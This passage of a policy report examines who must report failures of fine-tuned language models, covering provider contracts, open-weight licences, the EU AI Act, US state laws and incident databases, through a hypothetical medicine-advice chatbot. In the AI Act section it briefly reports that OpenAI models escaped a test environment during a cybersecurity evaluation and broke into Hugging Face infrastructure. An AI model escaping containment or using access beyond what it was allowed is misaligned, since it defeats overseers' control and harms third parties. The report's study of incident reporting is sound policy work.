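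Meta comes closest to a reporting clause. In its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, Meta asks users to report violations, bugs and other problems that could lead to a violation, and provides four channels, including a form for risky content produced by the model. Users don't have to make these reports, but the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* does bind them to the policy's rules, one of which forbids withholding known dangers of their AI system from end users. The advice service would therefore have to warn its patients about the double doses but could choose whether to tell Meta.

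Google has moved in the other direction. Its *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which cover the open-weight Gemma models released before Gemma 4, require anyone who passes on a modified version to include Google's restrictions on use in their own agreement with the recipient. Google may restrict uses that break the terms, and a firm that loses its licence must delete its copies, but Google doesn't ask for reports. In April 2026 it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 instead, a standard open-source licence, so that developers would not need to "navigate prescriptive terms of service" (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026). Google counts more than 100,000 variants of its Gemma models.

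Under Apache 2.0, a firm that redistributes a model must keep the original notices and state what it changed, and it loses its patent licence if it sues over patents in the model. The MIT licence requires little more than keeping the notice. Both licences disclaim responsibility for what the model does.

| Terms | Reports of harmful behaviour | Nearest thing to a duty to report | Does the provider promise to warn customers of harmful behaviour? |
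|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business agreement (May 2025 text) | Omits | Unauthorised access | No; only of updates that materially reduce functionality |
| Anthropic, business terms | Omits | Compromised or attacked account | No |
| Google, Gemini API additional terms (2024 text) | Omits | None | No |
| Meta, Llama 4 use policy | Invites | Known dangers, to end users | No |
| Google, Gemma terms, before Gemma 4 | Omits | Notice of modified files, to recipients | No |
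| Apache 2.0, including Gemma 4 | Omits | Notice of modified files, to recipients | No |
| MIT | Omits | None | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic require customers to report account break-ins promptly, so they know how to write a reporting requirement and evidently think small customers can comply with it. Their requirements cover threats to the service but not threats to the people who use its answers.

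### Use policies on open-weight models

A provider could add a reporting duty to its acceptable use policy, the list of forbidden uses that comes with some models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at how common such policies are. They examined the model cards (documents that describe each model to potential users) for the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

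Model cards were available for 99.6% of the models, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. Permissive open-source licences covered 61.4% of the models, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

The figure for safety fields may be too high, because Chae and colleagues identified safety content by searching for keywords, including ordinary words such as "capabilities" and "environment". A card that promoted its model's capabilities would count as covering information security, the most common category in the study. The figures for policies and licences are more reliable, because these are easier to identify than discussions of safety.

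The count of policies leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. A firm could download Qwen, fine-tune it and offer it to patients without learning that the policy exists.

Chae and colleagues doubt that many of these policies bind anyone, even firms that have seen them. A policy that restricts users needs their agreement, or at least clear notice, whereas an open-source licence gives everyone permission without needing their agreement. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms shown only through a link.

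The policy may also contradict the licence. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use and modify the model, and lists all the conditions for passing it on. A developer that publishes extra rules on its website is trying to withdraw rights the licence has already granted, and the licence will often take precedence. Model weights may not qualify for copyright, which requires a human author, and if they don't, a licence based on copyright has less force. Even a binding policy would be hard to enforce, because the developer can't see what firms do with a downloaded model.

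All this applies to a reporting duty too, perhaps more strongly, since the firm would have to act, not merely refrain from acting. A reporting duty also raises a problem under the EU's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some of the provider's obligations only if anyone may freely access, use, modify and redistribute them. Orrick warns that a provider could lose that exemption by adding contract terms. The European Commission allows reasonable safety restrictions on where people use a model, but it hasn't defined them precisely, and a duty to report failures is not clearly one of them.

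Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache 2.0 licence that includes a use policy. They also propose a "safety card" that gives a contact for safety concerns and recommends that firms test for safety regressions after any fine-tuning. Neither document would oblige a firm to report what it found. Chae and colleagues also suggest making users acknowledge the safety information before they download a model. A provider could use the same screen to give firms an address for reports. This would cost very little and, because it would only invite reports, would avoid most of the legal problems.

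### Why a firm may stay silent

A firm that reports a failure to its provider can also reveal that it has broken the provider's terms. OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Meta forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine with Llama 4, and Google's 2024 terms for Gemini banned medical advice altogether. If the advice service reports that its chatbot gave a wrong dose, it also tells the provider that the chatbot has been giving medical advice. A firm based in the EU that has fine-tuned one of Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, has an even stronger reason not to report, because Meta doesn't license those models to EU companies.

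The penalty could be loss of access. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken its usage policy, and accepts no liability for the resulting losses. OpenAI may also suspend customers who violate its policies. For a firm whose only product is a chatbot, a suspension of a few weeks might put it out of business.

A report also creates a dated record that the firm knew about the problem, which a patient's lawyer could use against it. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires customers to cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues it over an application they have built, and the agreement's usual cap on liability doesn't apply to those costs. A customer's own claim against OpenAI is generally capped at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, which is £4,800 for a firm that pays £400 a month. Anthropic has the same cap, but its customers have a narrower duty to cover its costs, mainly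 for claims about the data they supply and uses that break Anthropic's rules.

The same OpenAI agreement barred each side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission, so a firm that wanted to warn others publicly about an OpenAI model might need to ask OpenAI first.

A contractual penalty for silence can offset these costs only if the firm thinks discovery is likely enough. Suppose a report costs the advice service £5,000 in staff time and legal advice, and the contract sets a penalty of £50,000 for hiding a failure. If the firm cared only about money, it would report when it put the chance of discovery above 10%. That chance might be realistic if the model runs on the provider's platform. If it runs on the firm's own machine, the provider would probably learn of the failure only from an angry patient or a former employee, so even a large penalty might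 have little effect. The protection from suspension in the example clause therefore probably matters more than the threat to end the agreement, because it lowers the cost of reporting even when discovery is unlikely.

A small firm is unlikely to get that protection by asking for it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes a market in which a few providers supply many downstream firms. The advice service accepts its provider's standard terms by clicking a button or by using the provider's service.

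The imbalance also gives providers the power to require reports. Anthropic could impose a reporting duty on all its business customers by posting new terms and waiting 30 days. Small firms' weakness explains why they have no protection when they report, but not why providers don't demand reports. Providers may not want them, because somebody would have to read thousands of reports, many about ordinary mistakes, and a provider that had received a warning could no longer say it didn't know.

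Qian and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that competition will make firms more open. In their mathematical model, one provider sells fine-tuning to two rival firms. Policies that make the rivals compete harder on quality always benefit consumers and raise the provider's profits, but reduce the rivals' profits. The model doesn't cover failures or reports, but if it is roughly right, firms that fine-tune share an interest in keeping the quality of their products hard to compare, and published reports of failures would make comparison easier.

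### Pressure from customers, insurers and courts

The firm has other relationships in which it would lose more by staying silent. For example, a clinic that buys its chatbot can demand its own reporting clause. The firm needs the sale, and the clinic has patients and a reputation to protect. The clinic's staff also see patients in person, so they may learn that someone took a double dose, which no transcript would show. If the firm hid the problem, it could lose the clinic as a customer and, once word spread, other clinics too.

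Similarly, liability insurers commonly ask about known problems before they sell a policy and require prompt notice of claims, and a firm that keeps quiet may lose its cover. Under its own terms, Anthropic will defend a customer against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, unless the customer's late notice seriously harms the defence. Neither that promise nor OpenAI's equivalent covers a patient's injury, so the advice service would need its own insurance for the harm it is most likely to cause.

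Injured people can also sue for compensation under tort law. A firm that knew about the double doses and left the chatbot running would be much harder to defend than one that withdrew it the same day. It is less clear how much responsibility falls on the firm and how much on the provider. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that existing liability rules treat fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model, although it can change what the model does and how risky it is. Zhang proposes assigning liability according to who controlled the change, with a duty of care for the life of the tuned model and requirements that firms disclose risks and keep records. Under such rules, a firm could no longer easily blame the base model, and it would have a strong reason to keep the evidence listed in the example clause.

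These pressures are probably stronger than anything in the providers' current terms, at least for a firm with business customers and insurance. They still depend on the firm or a patient noticing the failure, and a firm with no testing staff may not. The information also goes to people with little reason to pass it on to the company that built the base model. The clinic wants a chatbot that works, the insurer wants to limit the claim, and the patient wants compensation. The next firm to fine-tune the model is not a party to any of their contracts, so it may not learn of the failure either.

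## The case for reporting duties set by law

A law can bind companies that have no contract with one another. It could require the advice service to report the double doses even if the service had downloaded its base model anonymously. It could also forbid the provider from punishing the service for reporting, and require the provider to warn every other firm it can reach.

Without such a law, the firm that reports pays the cost and other firms get the benefit. Suppose again that a report costs the service £5,000 and that 500 other firms have tuned the same base model. If the warning saved each of them £1,000 in repairs and complaints, they would save £500,000 in total and the service would gain nothing. Providers could change this by requiring reports in their standard terms, but none of the main ones does. A legal duty would also impose the same cost on competitors, so a firm that reports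 wouldn't lose business to one that doesn't.

A law that only requires firms to report failures, like a contract that does the same, does nothing about failures that nobody has noticed. To address those, the law would also have to require firms to look for failures, which usually costs more than reporting them.

### Regulating modifiers, providers or neither

Williams and colleagues compare three policies. In one, a government would regulate modifiers directly, with duties that could range from registration and documentation to testing the modified model and adding safeguards. One possible duty, similar to the clause drafted for the advice service, would require modifiers to monitor and record safety incidents and report them to the company that built the base model. Direct regulation would let an authority act against a dangerous model without waiting for the provider. Even a simple register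 would show how many modifiers there are, which nobody knows at present.

Alternatively, a government could require providers to test how fine-tuning might weaken a model, watch for harmful fine-tuning on their own platforms, vet customers who want to fine-tune, or run extra checks before allowing large changes. Providers are far fewer than modifiers and have the staff to do this work. But many of these measures would be impractical for open-weight models. For closed models, Williams and colleagues worry that providers would ban fine-tuning or store more conversations to prove their compliance.

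The lightest policy options are to clarify how existing liability law applies to modifiers or to publish voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues sketch guidance under which modifiers should choose only base models whose developers accept incident reports, and should report incidents promptly. Providers should encourage these reports and, where possible, tell a modifier if its changes seem to have increased risk. These steps make up most of a reporting system, but they would be voluntary, and a firm with no testing staff may never read the guidance.

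Existing law can force a company to act on a complaint. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google had to deal with defamatory autocomplete suggestions once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, expect courts to hold firms that fine-tune language models to a similar standard. The advice service would then have to correct its chatbot after a patient complained, but it wouldn't have to tell anyone else.

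Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, ensuring that any rules for providers cover later modifications, and regulating modifiers only if enough harm appears. Even then, a modifier would face duties only if it changed a regulated model and either knowingly altered the safeguards or had other reasons to expect unacceptable risk. This approach suits deliberate tampering better than accidents. The advice service would probably face no duties, because it thought it was only training the chatbot on its own past conversations.

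It also depends on evidence that may never become available. Williams and colleagues want governments to investigate harms involving foundation models and find out whether modified versions caused them. Few cases are known, but that might be because nobody has to report them.

### Drugs, aircraft and food

In other industries, a company that alters another's product often has to satisfy a regulator before selling it. Williams and colleagues describe how makers of generic drugs must show that their version is equivalent to the original. The American regulator requires evidence that the active ingredient, dosage form and strength are the same. In the EU and the UK, a company can make minor changes to an approved drug by notifying the regulator, but it needs approval for a change that could affect safety, quality or efficacy.

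Aviation has a similar scale. A company that wants to fit fuel-saving wing tips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. To get one, it must test both the new part and how the change affects the whole aircraft. A fundamental redesign may require a completely new certificate.

The rule about testing the whole aircraft applies well to fine-tuning, because training a model on one subject can change its answers on another. The rest applies less well, because drug and aircraft regulators compare the altered product with one they have already approved, and most base models have no such approval. New wing tips also take years to design, whereas a firm can fine-tune a model in an afternoon and do it again the next month.

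Both regimes mainly control what goes on sale. European food law is a more useful pattern for reporting because it covers what happens after someone finds a problem. Every food business must be able to name the companies that supplied a product and the companies that bought it. If an inspector finds a contaminated ingredient, the authorities can trace it back to its source and forward to the finished products, and the supplier often has to start a recall.

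A similar rule for AI would require anyone who modifies a model to record which base model they started from and what they changed. This would take minutes per training run and preserve the evidence an engineer needs to trace a failure back to its source. Tracing forward from a base model to its modified versions would be harder, because the provider of an open-weight model doesn't know who has downloaded it.

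### Who must tell whom under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, already contains reporting duties. It applies to AI offered in the EU, even if the company behind it is based elsewhere. The Act treats models and systems separately. A system is a model plus the other parts people need to use it, such as a chat window. The advice service would be the system provider of its chatbot, and a clinic that bought the chatbot would be the deployer.

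The most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. Examples in *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. A chatbot that advises patients about their medicines could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device, but may not be if it offers only general health information.

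Suppose it is high-risk and the clinic learns that a patient has become seriously ill after taking a double dose. According to Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, the clinic must tell the advice service immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the national authority that supervises such products. If the clinic can't reach the service, it takes over the service's duty to report.

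Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the service to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The service must report as soon as it establishes that its chatbot caused the harm or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. It must then investigate and correct the fault.

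If the patient rings a pharmacist and never takes the second tablet, nobody has suffered serious harm, so Article 73 doesn't apply. The clinic must still alert the service and the authority if it has reason to think the chatbot endangers patients. The Act covers some near misses as well as injuries.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and review information about how their systems perform in use, in proportion to the risk. Deployers must monitor the systems too and pass on relevant information, although Meyers and colleagues note that the Act does not make clear what counts as relevant.

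Far fewer duties apply if the chatbot isn't high-risk. An older EU product safety regulation, which the AI Act extends to all AI systems it covers, requires the service to inform the authorities if it has reason to believe its chatbot endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The service doesn't have to set up any monitoring, and the clinic has no duty to report.

A separate duty covers companies that build the most powerful models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which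 gives companies one less reason to stay silent.

Large companies have begun to deal with the AI Office over incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

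The advice service's base model is far smaller. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. If the base model has eight billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fourteenth of the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Unless the Commission classifies the model as a systemic risk on other grounds, its provider has no duty to report incidents.

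| Who learns of the failure | What triggers a duty to report | Whom they must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a high-risk system | A serious incident, or reason to think the system poses a risk | System provider or distributor, and the national authority |
| System provider, high-risk system | A serious incident | National authority |
| System provider, any system | Reason to believe the system poses a risk | National authority |
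| Deployer, other systems | Nothing | Nobody |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | A serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Provider of any other model | Nothing | Nobody |

### Where the reports stop

In the high-risk version of the example, the clinic tells the service, and both tell the authority. Neither has to tell the company that built the base model. If the service tells it anyway, the company has no duty to warn the 500 other firms that have tuned the same model. Meyers and colleagues identify both gaps. Even providers of models with systemic risk, who must report to the authorities, do not have to report to the firms that build on their models.

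The Act makes national authorities notify the Commission of serious incidents, so the Commission could notice that several incidents involved the same base model and contact the model's provider. This would work only if the reports named the base model, and only for incidents serious enough to reach the Commission.

Article 25(4) of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a component, including the model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the supplier will give the system provider to help it comply with the Act. The required information therefore goes from the supplier to the system provider. The article doesn't explicitly require the two companies to exchange warnings about incidents, though they could agree to do so. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these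 agreements, and an incident clause would fit well there.

The article is also hard to apply to open-weight models. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If the advice service built a high-risk chatbot on a downloaded Qwen model, it would apparently need a written agreement with Alibaba, even though Alibaba wouldn't know the service existed.

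Meyers and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may have left out providers of ordinary models on purpose, to limit their costs and leave the work to companies with better information. That is a fair reason not to make providers monitor their customers' systems, but it doesn't justify letting them keep quiet about dangers they already know of, since a warning requires no monitoring.

Meyers and colleagues propose requiring every company in the chain to share the information that others need to meet their own duties and resolve incidents. They note that the Act barely considers hosts, although a platform that carries many models could be central to monitoring them. They also want industry to build a shared system for incident reports, with standard forms and protection for trade secrets. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, with support or input from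 Amazon and Microsoft. Both companies are hosts and would have more work under a compulsory system than under one that industry designs.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

Most of the high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. If the advice service's chatbot is high-risk because it is a medical device, the service and the clinic probably have until August 2028 to comply.

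The duty to report serious incidents was due to start on 2 August 2026, less than a week after the postponement. It applies only to high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to have much effect before the new dates. The duties for models with systemic risk already apply.

Guidance on how to report was also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission only published a draft, with a reporting template, after that date and invited comments until 7 November 2025. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted one. In June 2026 the AI Office was still working on separate guidelines about responsibilities along the supply chain, which could explain what companies must share under Article 25(4).

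### The one-third rule

The advice service would have further duties if fine-tuning made it the provider of a new model. The Commission's guidelines treat a firm that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The service trained eight billion weights on 10 million tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is

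6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The threshold, a third of the compute used to train the base model, is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, about 500,000 times what the service's fine-tuning used. To pass it with this model, the service would have to train on five trillion tokens. At 2,000 conversations a day of 1,000 tokens each, collecting that many would take almost 7,000 years.

A firm that doesn't know how much computing power was used to train its base model compares its own use with a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 70,000 times what the service used. Under the guidelines, the one-third rule is an indicative criterion that may change later, but no plausible adjustment would make the rule cover a firm of this size.

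A modifier that became a provider still wouldn't have to report incidents if its model posed no systemic risk, because no provider of such a model has that duty. Hacker and Holweg also point to a passage in the Act's preamble that limits a modifier's duties to the changes it made. For example, it would have to add its new training data to the model's technical documentation.

The service is still a system provider, however little computing power it used, because it puts a chatbot on the market. The system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to rank job applicants. Because recruitment is a high-risk use, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing any of the model's weights. The company could have heavier reporting duties than a firm that fine-tunes a model to write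 product descriptions.

Retraining can also change a firm's role if the system is already high-risk. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys software that screens job applicants and regularly retrains it on the previous twelve months of applications. The retraining may slightly shift results between demographic groups. If the vendor's original safety assessment didn't anticipate such retraining, the retailer might have made a "substantial modification" and become the system provider. CERRE treats this as a grey area, so a small firm may not know whether it has the duties of a system provider or only those of a deployer.

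### American state laws

Three American states have passed laws on incident or safety reporting by developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives these developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning the advice service took about a 200-millionth of that, and training its base model took less than a hundredth. A wrong dose would also not normally count as a critical safety incident, a term that covers events such as a death caused by loss of control over a frontier model.

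New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. It applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. It will also require independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither law covers a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model on its own chats.

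### Sharing the work between provider and modifier

Hacker and Holweg doubt that computing power alone should decide who has duties. Even a little fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. They would keep a compute threshold but add a "consequence scan", in which the firm works out whom its changes might harm and how. If the scan revealed a major risk, the firm would count as the provider of the modified model even if it had used very little computing power.

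They illustrate this with a model that falsely accuses someone of a crime after being fine-tuned on news reports about similar accusations. They argue that a scan would have revealed the danger because the reports contained personal data. The double doses would be harder to foresee. A scan might well identify wrong medical advice as a risk, as it would for any chatbot that talks to patients, but it probably wouldn't reveal that a harmless sentence about a vitamin would reappear in answers about other medicines.

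Their broader proposal, "federated compliance", is better suited to this problem because it involves testing both models. The provider tests the base model on standard questions and publishes the results. The modifier repeats the tests on the tuned model and also tests it in the setting where customers will use it. If an insurance chatbot discriminates against some applicants but the base model doesn't, the fault lies in the modification. If both discriminate, Hacker and Holweg hold the original provider responsible.

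These comparisons need an unaltered copy of the base model. Hacker and Holweg therefore suggest a voluntary repository where providers would deposit reference copies, and a register where modifiers would describe their changes. To support the repository, they propose a new legal presumption. If a provider hadn't deposited its model, a court could assume the base model was at fault until the provider showed otherwise.

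This would give both companies a selfish reason to trace a failure, since each might hope to show that the other caused it. It would do less to warn others, because the two companies could settle who was to blame and pay the patient without telling the other firms that use the base model.

Hacker and Holweg accept that the full process would be too expensive for many small firms. They propose a simpler version based on consequence scans, codes of conduct and standard documents, with no change to the firms' liability for harm. But this version leaves out the side-by-side test, the part most likely to reveal the double doses.

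### The burden on small firms

Regulation often costs small firms more in proportion to their size, and Williams and colleagues treat this as a serious objection to regulating modifiers. Some firms might leave the market or never enter it. Others might ignore the rules because they couldn't afford to comply or didn't expect anyone to check. With thousands of modifiers to supervise, regulators would need more staff, and there might not be enough experts to do the required safety assessments properly.

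This objection is stronger against some duties than others. Suppose the advice service retrains its chatbot four times a year and has to pay £20,000 for a full safety assessment each time. It would spend £80,000 a year, even if nothing ever went wrong. A duty to report serious failures would cost it £5,000 in a year with one failure and nothing in a year without any. Small firms already have to report some workplace accidents and data breaches, so it isn't unreasonable to make them report a chatbot that has injured someone.

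Requiring providers to pass on warnings would cost small firms even less, and those firms would benefit most. The provider would need a contact address, someone to read the reports and a public page for warnings. Firms using a downloaded model could check that page too.

The objection is stronger against monitoring, which has to continue when nothing is wrong. But a law that required reports and not monitoring would mostly collect failures that patients had already noticed. Requiring a short comparison of the base and tuned models before each release would cost firms less than requiring a full assessment. Under the voluntary guidance that Williams and colleagues propose, providers would supply or recommend tests for modified models, so a firm of twelve people wouldn't have to design its own.

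## The case for detection by outsiders and incident databases

Every duty to report, whether in a contract or a statute, falls on a company that may lose money by reporting. The patient who got the bad advice would not lose a licence or customers by reporting it, and neither would her pharmacist, a local journalist, a consumer group or a university researcher who tests chatbots. These outsiders may also know things that no transcript contains, such as that she took both tablets and spent the night in hospital.

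Outsiders can also publish what they know. Suppose the patient's daughter complains to a newspaper and somebody adds the article to a public database of AI failures. A firm in another country that is about to fine-tune a model on its own old chats could find the case and ask its chatbot the same question. The firm wouldn't need a contract with the first firm, and nobody would need to know that it existed. This matters most for open-weight models, whose providers can't warn firms they don't know about.

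### How an event enters the AI Incident Database

Human editors run the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures modelled on the software industry's shared catalogue of known security holes. Its aim is to prevent similar incidents from recurring. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the collection when it had more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 articles and other documents.

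The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, including people who are unsure whether an event qualifies. Each submission needs a source, such as a news article, a court filing, a regulator's notice or a company's own disclosure. The editors accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it.

An editor then applies the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). These require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. The AI must also have helped to cause the harm. To decide this, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If the event already has a record, the editor adds the new source to it. Otherwise the editor creates a record with a cautiously worded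 title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for the companies, people and systems involved.

If the patient takes the double dose and falls ill, the event qualifies as an incident. It probably also qualifies if her pharmacist stops her just before she takes the tablets, because the database counts a near miss as an incident when something outside the AI system prevented the harm. Wrong answers that nobody relied on and errors that engineers find in testing usually don't qualify. The database therefore leaves out most safety regressions that firms catch in time, although other firms could learn just as much from them.

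The guide has no step for editors to notify the companies involved. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI failures and found no process for sharing reports with affected companies or authorities in four of them, including the AI Incident Database. The provider of the base model would have to come across the record, or the original article, on its own.

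The database is growing steadily. Atherton, one of its editors, lists the new records every three months. *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025). Later lists had 108 for November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026) and 148 for May to July 2026. From August 2025 to July 2026, the numbering rose from 1,152 to 1,618, or about 40%. Some of the new records concern old events, including a wrongful arrest in 2021.

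### How the OECD's monitor works

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger collection that language models compile from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small OpenAI model reads a summary of each event and discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger model then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

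The models then classify each article, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes a title and summary from three articles in leading outlets and adds labels such as type of harm, severity, country and industry. It also compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to determine whether they should be merged. The OECD does not check the facts in the articles.

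The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to enter the monitor as a separate event. An investigation that traced the double doses to the firm's training file might take weeks, so a reader who found the first record might never see the explanation. The AI Incident Database handles this better because its editors can attach a new source to an old record at any time.

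According to OECD figures, the monitor contained about 17,000 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 18,100 in early October. Its normal growth rate is unclear because the methodology gives the daily average as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

The OECD's monitor currently draws only on news articles. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and public submissions. The submissions would follow its common reporting framework, which has 29 questions about an incident, only seven of them compulsory. Longpre and colleagues report that some countries, including the Netherlands, already use the framework to share information internally. Neither the OECD's description of the monitor nor the AI Incident Database's guide mentions notifying the companies in a story.

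### What the records contain

A firm that finds the double-dose case in either collection would want to know whether its own chatbot is at risk. That depends on which base model the first firm used and how that firm changed it.

| What the second firm would ask | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and who was harmed? | Yes | Yes |
| Which company deployed the system? | Yes, if a source names it | Not a listed field, though the summary may name it |
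| What was the base model? | Only if a source names it; no separate field | Not a listed field |
| Had anyone fine-tuned it? | No field | Not a listed field |
| How big was the firm? | No field | Not a listed field |
| What was the technical cause? | In a separate classification that covers some incidents | Not a listed field |

The AI Incident Database has a field for the developer, meaning whoever built, trained or supplied the technology. In this case both the advice service and the provider of its base model would fit, and the field wouldn't show which of them introduced the fault. Editors are not allowed to guess the developer's name from circumstantial evidence. The rule is sensible, but a journalist writing about a small firm may be unable to find out which model the firm downloaded.

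The gap also makes patterns hard to spot. The database's editors can mark an event as a "variant" of an earlier one if it involved the same system, similar causes and similar harm. If the system behind either event is unknown, they normally record a looser connection. Two small firms could therefore tune the same base model and make the same mistake, and the database could link the two events only loosely or not at all.

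Some incidents also have a technical analysis that gives the likely cause and the analyst's confidence in it. Paeth and colleagues counted 188 of these analyses in 2024, covering at most a quarter of the collection. They found that reports often lacked the technical detail needed to tell one failure from another.

In Atherton's list for May to July 2026, none of the 122 titles from Incidents 1471 to 1592 mentions fine-tuning. Twenty name a well-known chatbot or model (ChatGPT or GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude or Copilot). A few name local businesses or individual lawyers, but the titles don't give a firm's size, so they can't be used to count small deployers. This is only a rough check, because the articles behind the titles may mention fine-tuning. Searching the full text of the database, which anyone can download, would be a much better test.

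### Which failures get in

The advice service's failure can reach either collection only if the patient or someone close to her realises that the advice was wrong and tells a journalist or posts about it. Unless a post is enough for inclusion, a news outlet must then decide that a mistake by a twelve-person company is worth a story. A deepfake of a president doesn't face these obstacles, because millions of people may see it and many of them will know it is false.

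The contents of the AI Incident Database reflect this difference. In an analysis by MIT researchers, who used a language model to classify every incident, systems that generate images, voices or video account for about half. In Atherton's list, scams and political manipulation make up 52 of the 148 new records. The group that covers dangerous advice from chatbots has 11, including cases of self-harm, delusion and help with planning violence.

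Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent prominent companies, spectacular events, wealthy countries and reporting in English, and to underrepresent harm inside private organisations or during routine administration. Famous products also have far more users, so they would appear more often even if journalists covered every company equally.

Media attention also changes over time. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a study of the OECD's data, sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some have received a shrinking share, though those harms haven't necessarily become rarer.

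Neither the OECD nor Atherton and McGregor estimate how many incidents they miss, although the OECD says its monitor probably holds only a subset. In the earlier hypothetical case, the 500 firms together produce 100 dangerous answers a day, or 36,500 a year. By comparison, the AI Incident Database added 466 records in a year for all kinds of AI failure worldwide.

Editors can correct some of the bias by searching for neglected cases. After seeing reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton worked backwards through the local press and added a cluster of incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. An editor could do the same for small firms by searching trade magazines, local papers and consumer complaints, though this would still find only failures that somebody had written about.

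### Learning from a biased record

The people who run the AI Incident Database describe it as a map of documented events and don't claim that it measures how common failures are. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to use its counts to compare companies' safety without knowing how much people use each product.

This is a good reply to the complaint about bias, because one entry about double doses, rather than 36,500, would be enough to show other firms what to test. The missing technical details are a more serious problem. If a record only describes a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose, a firm that reads it can ask its own chatbot about doses, which it might have done anyway. The firm might never think to search its training file unless the record traced the advice to a harmless sentence about a vitamin in old customer chats.

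Aviation shows how much an industry can learn from its failures. The AI Incident Database notes that deaths per passenger mile in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970. It credits decades of improvements to safety systems and training, so incident reports account for only part of the decline.

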